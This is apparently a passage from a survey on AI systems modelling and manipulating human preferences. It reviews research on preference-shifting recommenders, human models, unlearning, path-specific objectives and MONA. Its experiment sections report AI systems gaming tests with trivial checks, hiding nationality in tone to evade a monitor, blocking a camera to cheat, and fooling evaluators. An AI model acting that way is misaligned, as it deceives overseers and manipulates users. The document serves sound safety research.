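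People without a settled preference may still want help forming one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say how deep it should be. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants who were unsure went on to state a preference 85% of the time when they asked to see examples and 75% of the time when they asked for an explanation.

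The study counted any written preference as a success, so it can't show whether different examples would have led people to want a different sweater. In Saracay and colleagues' shopping benchmark, each simulated user has a target product from the start and only needs help recognising what matters about it. That makes success measurable, but it excludes the hard case, in which the assistant's examples help determine the target.

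Suppose that nobody prefers A or B until they hear the question. After the neutral question, half of people want A and half want B. After the leading question, 90% want A. People now truly want what they say they want, so the leading question scores 9.4 on true preferences as well. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, which makes this case more plausible. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

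No uninfluenceable process can discover what such a person wants, because the question itself determines what they want. The designers could define the goal as whatever the person would have said in reply to the neutral question, but then they have to decide which question has authority. Slovic discusses two responses. One is to admit that people who design questions build preferences more than they uncover them, and to do this building carefully and openly. The other comes from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors seeking informed consent help to construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing this.

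### Whose evaluation should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of people whose preferences change. A person's state of mind, θ (theta), determines their reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a believer. A system that maximizes the total of his reactions over enough steps will convert him, much as the recommender cultivated a taste for angry political clips.

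The model shows which actions lead to which state of mind, but not which state of mind should judge them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's, at each moment | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final | The person's, at the end | Allows any influence they end up approving of |
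| Initial | The person's, at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic | The person's, for the current step only | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
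| Privileged | One the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which is correct |
| Unambiguous | Every one the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective. Ordinary RLHF resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Correcting for cognitive biases, as Evans and colleagues did with the diner who avoided the doughnut shop, is an example of the privileged objective, so using a bias model still involves choosing among these objectives.

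Even a system that uses people's initial evaluation can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Later evaluations sometimes deserve more weight. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift gradually during a study. If they were working out what they thought, their later answers reflect better-formed preferences, and an AI system should follow those. Other shifts may be illegitimate, and a system can't tell the two kinds apart without knowing what caused them.

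The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It permits an action only if every evaluation the person could come to hold rates the result at least as good as what would happen without the system. The leading question can still pass this test. Suppose that without the assistant, the person would get neither A nor B. The leading question makes the assistant deliver A 90% of the time, which is worth 9 on average to someone who wants A and 0.4 to someone who wants B. Both are better than nothing, so the rule permits it. But suppose that without the assistant, half of people would have settled on each option and got it. That outcome is worth 5 on average by the first evaluation and 2 by the second, so the leading question fails, because 0.4 is less than 2. Whether the rule blocks the leading question therefore depends on what would have happened without the assistant, which Carroll and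 colleagues acknowledge is hard to determine in practice.

Their examples are deliberately simple and show only that each objective can fail, not how often. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

### Tests that change the person

An assistant could avoid some of these mistakes if it knew which errors a particular person makes, but it often can't learn this from choices alone. Biechy and colleagues propose testing a gambler for confirmation bias by cancelling the payouts of a machine the gambler trusts, but this also affects the gambler.

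In the simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell biased and unbiased gamblers apart with 95% accuracy. When gamblers were free to leave the machine, the test took about 27 rounds, but an unbiased gambler went through only about 10 forced failures.

The 16-failure test correctly identifies the bias, but the formulas behind it show that it also changes the gamblers' beliefs. Both start out believing that the machine pays out about 83% of the time. After 16 failures, the unbiased gambler's estimate falls to about 23%, which is wrong if the machine is a good one that the observer has tampered with. The biased gambler mistakes nearly every failure for a win, so his estimate rises to about 95%.

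Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that observers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend testing only people who have consented, with little at stake and real evidence against their beliefs. They also warn that an observer might mistake a correct belief for a bias. When they used a small language model as the observer, its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most about 68% of the time. All the gamblers were simulated, so nobody knows how well the test would work on people, who might leave simply because they were annoyed.

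The result is also dual-use, since a casino could use it to find customers who will keep playing through their losses.

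## Should AI systems be kept from modelling people at all?

An assistant that can't predict how people will answer has no way to plan a misleading question. Some researchers have therefore proposed building AI systems that know as little about people as possible. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) asks safety researchers to put more effort into highly capable systems that work without human models. The paper is concerned with any model of human thought or behaviour, not only models of human error.

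One argument against letting AI systems model people relies on the distinction between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good. A human model captures the procedures, and a system that tries hard enough to satisfy those procedures may stop serving what people want.

### Designs made to be approved

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, engineers ask a highly capable AI system to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. It produces sensible-looking designs, with arguments and metrics to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers' trust in these designs should depend on whether the system has a model of people.

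Suppose an AI system produces 100 designs, 50 of them good, and engineers approve all the good ones. If the system has no information about the engineers, they might catch 45 of the 50 bad designs and so approve 55 in total, of which 91% are good. If the system has a model of what engineers find convincing and what they overlook, they might catch only 10 of the bad designs and approve 90, of which 56% are good. The number of good designs is the same in both cases, but the engineers' approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good in the second.

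Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, because the designs already reflect the human judgement that is supposed to check them. They compare it to an exam. A student's score is a fair measure of what they know if they studied the material, but if they studied past papers instead, it mostly measures how well they pass exams.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but does not remove it. If engineers reject every design with a visible flaw, adjust the system and try again, they may end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when engineers do an audit. A system with a human model can check every design it considers against that model.

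The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives the argument some support, because training a model on tests like the evaluators' own helped its faulty programs get past the evaluators.

### How close is modelling to manipulation?

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building a system. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the goal, a system meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy people will try to make them miserable. A faulty system that understood psychology could also hide its activities from its operators or manipulate them. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change in design could turn one into the other. The two adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, which differed only in their goals, are a small example of this.

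One critic replied that this argument would also rule out useful work. For example, a data scientist at a police department might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can concentrate on those. A system for planning the perfect crime would need similar predictions, but the critic did not think this was a good reason to cancel the project.

The critic is right that a predictor isn't dangerous merely because a dangerous system would contain something like it. But the police model is simple enough for a person to inspect, and it only outputs probabilities, so someone would have to build a planner around it to make it dangerous. A highly capable AI system may already make plans, and people may be unable to follow how it makes them.

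Garrabrant later made this difficulty of inspection his main concern. In a 2021 debate about human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he still thought that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but he worried more about what overseers could learn by looking inside it. He suggested that after perhaps 20 years of work, they might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a very capable system is modelling people to manipulate them or to do what they asked. If he is right, overseers could enforce a ban on thinking about people more easily than a ban on manipulation.

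He compared his idea for a check to a method of making credit scoring fairer. Developers test whether a second program can predict an applicant's race from the scoring network's last layer, and train the network until the second program can't. Overseers would look for information about people in a similar way, though he thought they would need a much better test.

### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagreed

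Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. But he argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on who trains it. A system that does marketing has to learn a lot about people, while one that solves physics problems does not, even if people supply the feedback for both.

Garrabrant answered that the kind of feedback matters too. A physics system may learn little about people if they score only its results, but it learns a great deal about how they think if they also judge its reasoning, as many safety proposals require. Shah agreed and, using numbers he admitted were invented, guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply what a physics system learns about people by ten, but add only about 1% for a marketing system. Close oversight would then make the most difference in tasks where a system could otherwise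 have remained ignorant of people.

This leaves a choice between two risks. A system that gets no feedback on its reasoning has to search for a long time to discover how to reason, and may end up thinking in ways nobody understands, while a system that gets this feedback may learn enough about its overseers to fool them. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is greater and wanted researchers to explore both approaches. Shah was more optimistic and expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation.

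Shah also thought that ignorance of people would give the most protection when a system is only somewhat more capable than humans. A far more capable system might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control those resources, and it could then quickly learn to deceive them. Garrabrant agreed that ignorance could only be a temporary measure.

They also differed on whether a system confined to science would be useful enough. Shah himself cited DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do some excellent science without knowing about people. Garrabrant thought there was a reasonable chance that a more general system of this kind would be safer, and a small but real chance that it could do enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. When asked for an example, he suggested it might invent a way to scan brains in detail,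 but he had no worked-out plan.

Shah expected that learning to reason from people would usually be far easier than doing so from scratch. Considering the whole plan, he thought an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided modelling people. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Kumar and Garrabrant had acknowledged many of these difficulties and said that their arguments were not meant to be decisive. If an AI had no model of humans, people would have to specify exactly what they want, and they usually leave something out. An AI designing a transit system, for example, might not realise that passengers hate walking half a mile between platforms. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it.

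Shah had put this more strongly in an earlier reply, arguing that limiting what an AI system knows about people limits how useful it can become. A system could do a vast number of things, and it needs information to pick out the few that people want. The more of this information it has, the more useful it can be and the better it understands people.

### Could a capable system work it out anyway?

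*Behaviorist genie*, an older entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes an AI system that may model minds only in approved, limited ways. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind. Such a system might still be very good at understanding materials and technology. But to enforce a ban this strict, its designers would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a person, even as part of modelling something that people only partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the weather in a warming climate.

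In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted the ban would help much. He argued that if a system is safe only while it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

Christiano separately considered hiding information about people for a narrower purpose, to get a system to answer questions honestly. A system trained to answer questions might instead learn to predict what a human would say, which could earn it the same reward. If it couldn't predict people, it might have to answer honestly. He decided against relying on this, because anything people make reveals something about how they think, and the training itself shows the system which answers they accept. He was also wary of any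 safety measure that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

He also identified a problem with checks like the one Garrabrant described. A program that searches a system for facts about people must not already contain those facts, or its success would not show that the system contains them. This is easy to arrange with race in credit scoring, because race varies from one applicant to the next. Facts about human nature are the same every time, so the program could learn them itself. Developers could prevent this by giving the program little time or computing power, but then the system might be able to disguise the facts it contains.

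Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued that a general reasoner could rebuild an ability that developers had removed. Suppose developers build a system with a separate part for manipulating people, then switch that part off. The system still needs a general ability to learn skills its designers didn't foresee, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. It could use that ability to learn how to manipulate people, and it would have a reason to, because manipulating people is useful for almost any goal.

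Byrnes thought it more promising to change the system's motives. Developers would build a detector for thoughts about manipulation and make the system drop any thought that triggered it. He expected such a detector could mostly work, but doubted that anyone could build one that always works. The detector would also have to distinguish modelling people to manipulate them from modelling them to help, which Garrabrant considered hopeless.

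### Leaving people out of the training data

Nobody seems to have tried to train a capable language model without knowledge of people, but experiments on other subjects show how hard it is to restore knowledge left out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of all documents. The models learned much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject. However, they could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

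In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth.

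Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. A list of cognitive biases is precise knowledge, and a filter could remove it. But a model could pick up the usefulness of flattery from novels, advertisements, family quarrels on internet forums and many other kinds of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. To keep a model from learning psychology this way, developers would have to remove most of what people have written.

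Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much a model can infer about a withheld skill from the rest of its data. They trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested how well the models predicted which legal reply a player chose to the first check in other games. These models ranked the player's move first 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks were clearly worse at recognising which moves were legal.

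Models also needed little data to recover a withheld skill. Marosi and Antal removed nearly all documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they put the documents back, the model made up half of its lost accuracy with 2.1% of the data that an ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In another test, they withheld the training signal for naming countries' capitals. Partway through training, two such models needed 15% and 22% of the usual data to learn the capitals. By the end of training, they needed 1–2%.

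These results support Byrnes's argument, because they show that a model needs less data to learn a withheld skill as it improves in general. They also qualify Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better in larger models, because although the gap that a filter leaves grows as models improve, a better model can close it with less data.

Still, chess and capitals are very different from human psychology, and the researchers supplied the missing data themselves. A system that never encountered people or their writing would have nothing to relearn from. But a chatbot gets new evidence about people from every conversation its developer trains it on.

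### Removing the knowledge afterwards

Developers could also train a model on everything and then try to remove some of what it learned, which is called unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills language models can learn in initial training, and notes that even specialised unlearning methods have proved easy to reverse. Marosi and Antal found the same in chess, where models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire the skill as models from which it had been removed.

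Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing knowledge during the initial training. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 training steps they used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text someone would need to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

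| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then a standard unlearning method | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression meant that restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much text, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used in the initial training. The model also got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The subjects closest to human psychology include history, law, medicine and ordinary conversation, so suppressing knowledge of psychology could do much wider damage.

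Removing the behaviour may make more sense than removing the knowledge. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that a model that lies about a fact still has the correct information, so developers need to remove the link between the situation and the lie. Its method therefore pairs two answers to the same question, one from a context that leads the model to deceive and one from a neutral context. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems, because models represent them differently.

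Like deception, manipulation draws on knowledge that also has good uses. A model could use the same knowledge of grief to comfort a widow or to sell her something. Removing only the harmful behaviour would keep the knowledge available for good uses, but it would give up the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted ignorance to provide, because the model would still know how to manipulate people if the removal failed.

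### Avoidance in the age of language models

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Leading developers have since relied heavily on human text, and then on human feedback. The leading systems that now prove new theorems also learned from this text, so they acquired knowledge of people along with mathematics. Mathematics had seemed one of the best candidates for a subject that AI could master without learning about people.

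An AI system might still be able to learn advanced mathematics without human text, but a developer who tried this would have to give up a method that works while competitors kept using it. This is the loss of usefulness that Christiano thought nobody would accept. Avoiding models of people remains practical for narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which have little use for them.

In mathematics, an independent audit can also come from a program that checks a formal proof step by step. Persuasive arguments can't sway the program, so its results are reliable even if the system that wrote the proof models human psychology expertly. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Transit systems have no comparable checker, but engineers can rely less on their impressions by testing designs in an independent traffic simulation.

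Developers could also withhold only the most revealing data, such as detailed records of people's choices. Centaur's improvement over Llama suggests that general text alone teaches a model rather little about how people err. Without such records and individual users' histories, a system would lack some of the most useful evidence for exploiting people's mistakes.

Withholding data about people's choices would do little to stop anyone who already had the records, because a predictor of familiar choices takes little computing power to train. It would also hold back systems meant to help people, probably more than it would hold back sellers, who can fall back on trial and error.

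## Can a system learn from a model of human error without planning through it?

Designers could let a system learn how people err, rather than keep it ignorant of them, and remove whatever it gains by causing those errors. In several proposals of this kind, the system may use a bias model to interpret what people do, but when it compares its own options, it gets no credit for results that come from changing what people do or want. In the vending machine example, such a system could subtract the 2 points of immediacy and conclude that the customer prefers fruit, but it would have no reason to add flashing lights.

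### Cutting the path through a person's taste

Researchers analyse these designs with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The points in a diagram stand for the system's actions, its rewards, and other things in the world. In the diagram for a recommender rewarded for each click, an arrow runs from the post it shows today to that day's clicks. A longer path runs from the post to the user's taste, and then to later clicks.

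A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a diagram allows such an incentive only if arrows lead from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path exists. Arrows into the action only carry information. A recommender can therefore know a user's taste without an incentive to change it, as long as its reward doesn't depend on the changes it causes.

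Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to cut the path through taste. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example, because a designer who wanted to reward a recommender for improving them would have to decide which beliefs are better. It may be wiser to remove any reward for influencing them.

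A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the user's taste would develop after it. The recommender then scores every post as if taste developed that way, whichever post it shows. For example, suppose it has to choose between two posts:

| Post | Clicks now | Later clicks from changed taste | Total | Total with taste at its baseline |
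|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

An ordinary recommender that plans ahead shows X, because X would bring 11 clicks and Y only 8. If the recommender instead counts clicks with the user's taste held at its baseline, Y gets 7 and X gets 5, so it shows Y. The platform loses three clicks, and the user sees the post they like better today. Y still changes the user's taste a little, but the recommender isn't rewarded for that change.

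A system trained this way can still respond to changes it didn't cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river, and the long way is worth only 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that scores its actions as if the person will stay put gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

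A system with a bias model could likewise respond to people's mistakes, and might even profit from them, without causing them. Suppose the vending machine's designer treats the pull of the situation as delicate and holds it at 2. The machine then predicts that customers will choose crisps 80% of the time with or without flashing lights, so it has no incentive to add the lights. But it can still fill its shelves with crisps and profit from the impatience customers already have.

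If the designer holds the pull at 0, the machine predicts that customers will want crisps 35% of the time, which also removes that incentive. But customers who choose on the spot will still want crisps 80% of the time, so a machine stocked for 35% will run out. A path-specific objective makes a system plan for a world that differs from the real one, which may make its plans worse.

### Who chooses the baseline?

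Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set a baseline. The designer can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, assume a simple rule for how taste develops, or freeze taste as it is now. The choice can change the result. Suppose post X is the first part of a series, and showing it makes the later parts available. The user would ignore those parts today, but friends are about to get the user interested in the subject anyway, which would lead to clicks on three of them. Y still wins by 7 to 5 if taste is frozen, but X wins by 8 to 7 if the baseline is taste as it would have developed without the recommender.

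Experiments can't fully settle such cases. To measure X's score directly, a designer would have to show X to the user and record their clicks while their taste developed as if they had never seen X. Farquhar and colleagues note that even unlimited experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Designers therefore need a simulation or a model of how people change.

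Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated platform with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three baselines slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. A recommender that predicts users well keeps showing them topics they like, which strengthens those tastes even if it has no incentive to do so. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

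In the same simulation, another design moved recommenders to different groups of users at every step, so they would benefit less from tastes they had cultivated. This slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

Path-specific objectives protect people only if their tastes or beliefs are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence seldom does harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which is hard to open by fumbling but easy to open for someone who knows where to press. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides, but admit that stability is hard to prove. Stability may be weaker where many people rely on one adviser, such as the coding agent that kept favouring the same options even when nobody had given it a side to argue for.

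### Protecting the people who give feedback

When people's judgements determine a system's reward, those judgements are a delicate part of the world. Reward tampering is when a system interferes with the source of its reward, and manipulating the people who give feedback is one form of it.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several earlier proposals as special cases of their method. Everitt and colleagues suggested having a system judge future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. They also suggested using the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy. This resembles an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the system's actions never change the goal. For recommenders, they proposed learning a model of a person's preferences and then freezing it, so that the recommender is rewarded according to the frozen model rather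 than the person's changing reactions.

Freezing the model removes the reward for changing the person, but it also preserves any mistakes in the model. A model that learned from the vending machine's records without allowing for the pull of immediate rewards would go on rewarding crisps, even if the customer later explained that they wanted fruit. If the designers update the model periodically, a system that plans beyond the next update again has an incentive to influence the person.

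In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a different approach called decoupled approval, in which the person judges an action other than the one the system takes. For example, suppose a rater values an honest answer at 3 and a flattering one at 1, but adds 3 points to whatever they judge just after being flattered. If they rate the answer they received, the flattering answer gets 4 and the honest one gets 3. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two answers independently, gives the person one and asks them to rate the other. If it flatters people half the time, the flattery adds an average of 1.5 points to either rating, so the honest answer gets 4.5 and the flattering one gets 2.5.

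This works because a flattering answer no longer raises its own rating more than the ratings of other answers. Decoupled approval doesn't correct a rater who, like the one in the loan example, overrates every flattering answer they read. It also suits a robot better than a chatbot, because a person can judge a proposed movement before the robot makes it, but a chatbot's answer has already affected the person by the time they judge it.

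### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some manipulation takes several steps, such as winning someone's trust in order to betray it later. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to do this because it normally credits each action with rewards that arrive much later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their senior author is Rohin Shah, who had argued for relying on human oversight instead of keeping systems ignorant of people. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains a system to maximise

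immediate reward + approval

at each step separately. Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, and it must depend on what the overseer expects, never on what actually happened.

In the example of the two posts, a recommender that counts only today's clicks shows Y. But if the overseer foresees the changes in taste and approves whatever will bring the most clicks, approval adds 6 to X and 1 to Y, and the recommender shows X again. MONA prevents the system from learning schemes that bring reward later and that the overseer doesn't understand or approve of, but it doesn't prevent manipulation that the overseer wants.

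The overseer's approval matters as much as the short-sightedness. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, a trustee trained only on each round's earnings would never learn to repay generously at first and keep more later, because repaying costs money now. For the same reason, it would never learn to repay fairly unless the overseer's approval made up for the cost.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests it hadn't written.

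In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised these summaries. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

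In the third, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the original data for a version with a neural network and reports that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none with MONA.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can stop a system from learning multi-step tricks, but none of them involved manipulating a person, and the language models' tasks had only two steps. The result also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the model being trained learned to hint at the nationality again, because the copy responded to the hints.

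A human overseer who waits to see how people react before approving an action could create the same problem. Relying on a forecast can also go wrong. If the overseer asked traders in a prediction market how well an action would turn out, traders who had noticed the trick might predict a high score without saying why.

Approval that avoids these problems may be hard to supply. The first experiments on the grid used an ideal overseer, and the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced this overseer with one that had learned its judgements from examples, the agent still never cheated in the best run, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely completes its task has few opportunities to cheat. The agent may just have had too little practice, since this small pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million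 in the original experiments.

MONA doesn't remove the reward for manipulation within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, because one flattering answer can earn a high rating immediately. They also prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for its current action, such as by misleading a rater about the action's likely results. They advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate. That may be difficult in a conversation, where a single message can contain more claims than anyone can check.

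MONA also limits a system's ability, because a system that learns only plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that no person would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Charging a recommender for changing people

A path-specific objective ignores changes in users' tastes, whereas a penalty lowers the system's score for causing them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a network on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how their tastes would change under a new recommender. A platform could do this before releasing the recommender.

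They then reward the recommender for how much users enjoy what they choose, how much they would have enjoyed it with their initial tastes, and how much they would have enjoyed it with their "natural" tastes. Natural tastes are those users would develop if the platform chose posts at random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

The table shows the results for simulated users. Higher numbers mean more engagement.

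| Judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it led people to choose things they would not originally have cared for. Adding the penalty reversed this effect and reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction as the far-sighted one, though less strongly, so training a system to ignore the future may not be enough to keep it from shifting people's tastes.

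A penalty discourages influence but doesn't rule it out. Suppose initial and natural tastes are the same in the example of the two posts. With equal weights, X scores 11 + 5 + 5 = 21 and Y scores 8 + 7 + 7 = 22, so Y wins. If X's effect on taste had added 8 later clicks instead of 6, X would have won by 23 to 22. The designer has to decide how many clicks a change in someone's taste is worth.

The method also needs a model that predicts how each recommendation will change a person, which is the kind of model a manipulator would want. If that model is wrong, the penalty will be wrong too. Carroll and colleagues' learned model overestimated the natural-taste score of the far-sighted recommender without a penalty, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked that recommender below the one with a penalty, and a recommender trained entirely on the learned model did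 nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users. Real people may change in more complicated ways, and nobody can check a model's predictions against people's true tastes.

Some systems are also supposed to change people. If a tutor's designers held the student's understanding at its baseline, a useless lesson would score the same as a good one. They could instead hold the student's confidence or trust in the tutor fixed and let understanding vary, but a good explanation affects all three. To use any of these methods on a tutor or a therapist, designers would have to distinguish influence through reasons from influence through errors and show that distinction in the diagram.

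### Predictors that don't act

Another proposal is to build a system that only predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a language model that has learned only to predict what data will look like. The user gives it an observation, such as the beginning of a document, and it predicts what would probably come next. They assume that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses one to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor could contain a very good model of human error and have no reason to exploit it.

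However, a predictor can estimate only what could appear in its data. Hubinger and colleagues compare the data-collection process to a camera. The user can ask what the camera will show, but not whether the picture is true. A predictor could estimate what the vending machine's customer will buy or write in a survey. The user can't directly ask it what the customer prefers on reflection, because nobody has ever recorded that. The predictor is therefore more useful to a seller than to a value learner.

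The larger problem is that someone else can attach a planner to a model of human error. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if people always chose the action predicted to result in the most happy people, they might get people who only look happy on camera. Dezfouli and colleagues' learner model only made predictions until they trained an adversary against it. A similar program could run a predictor on a thousand displays and pick the one predicted to sell the most crisps.

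A predictor can also produce manipulation without a planner. If someone gives it the first half of a swindler's letter, the most accurate prediction of the second half continues the swindle. Hubinger and colleagues think that choosing carefully what to ask can avoid many such problems, but safety then depends on whoever is asking. Developers also don't usually leave language models as predictors. Anthropic describes starting with a predictor that has to model the beliefs and desires of the people it writes about, then training it further into an assistant that acts.

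### Is there a separate model to wall off?

A causal influence diagram can show a person's taste as a separate node, and a designer can cut the arrows connected to it. In a large language model, however, the same network interprets the user's words, predicts how people behave and chooses the reply. Researchers have begun to look for the part of the network that represents the user, and to test whether they can change it without changing everything else.

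*What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that several open chatbots contain a "user model", patterns of internal activity that correspond to guesses about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces such guesses to individual neurons, for example, when a model infers someone's gender from a liking for heavy weights.

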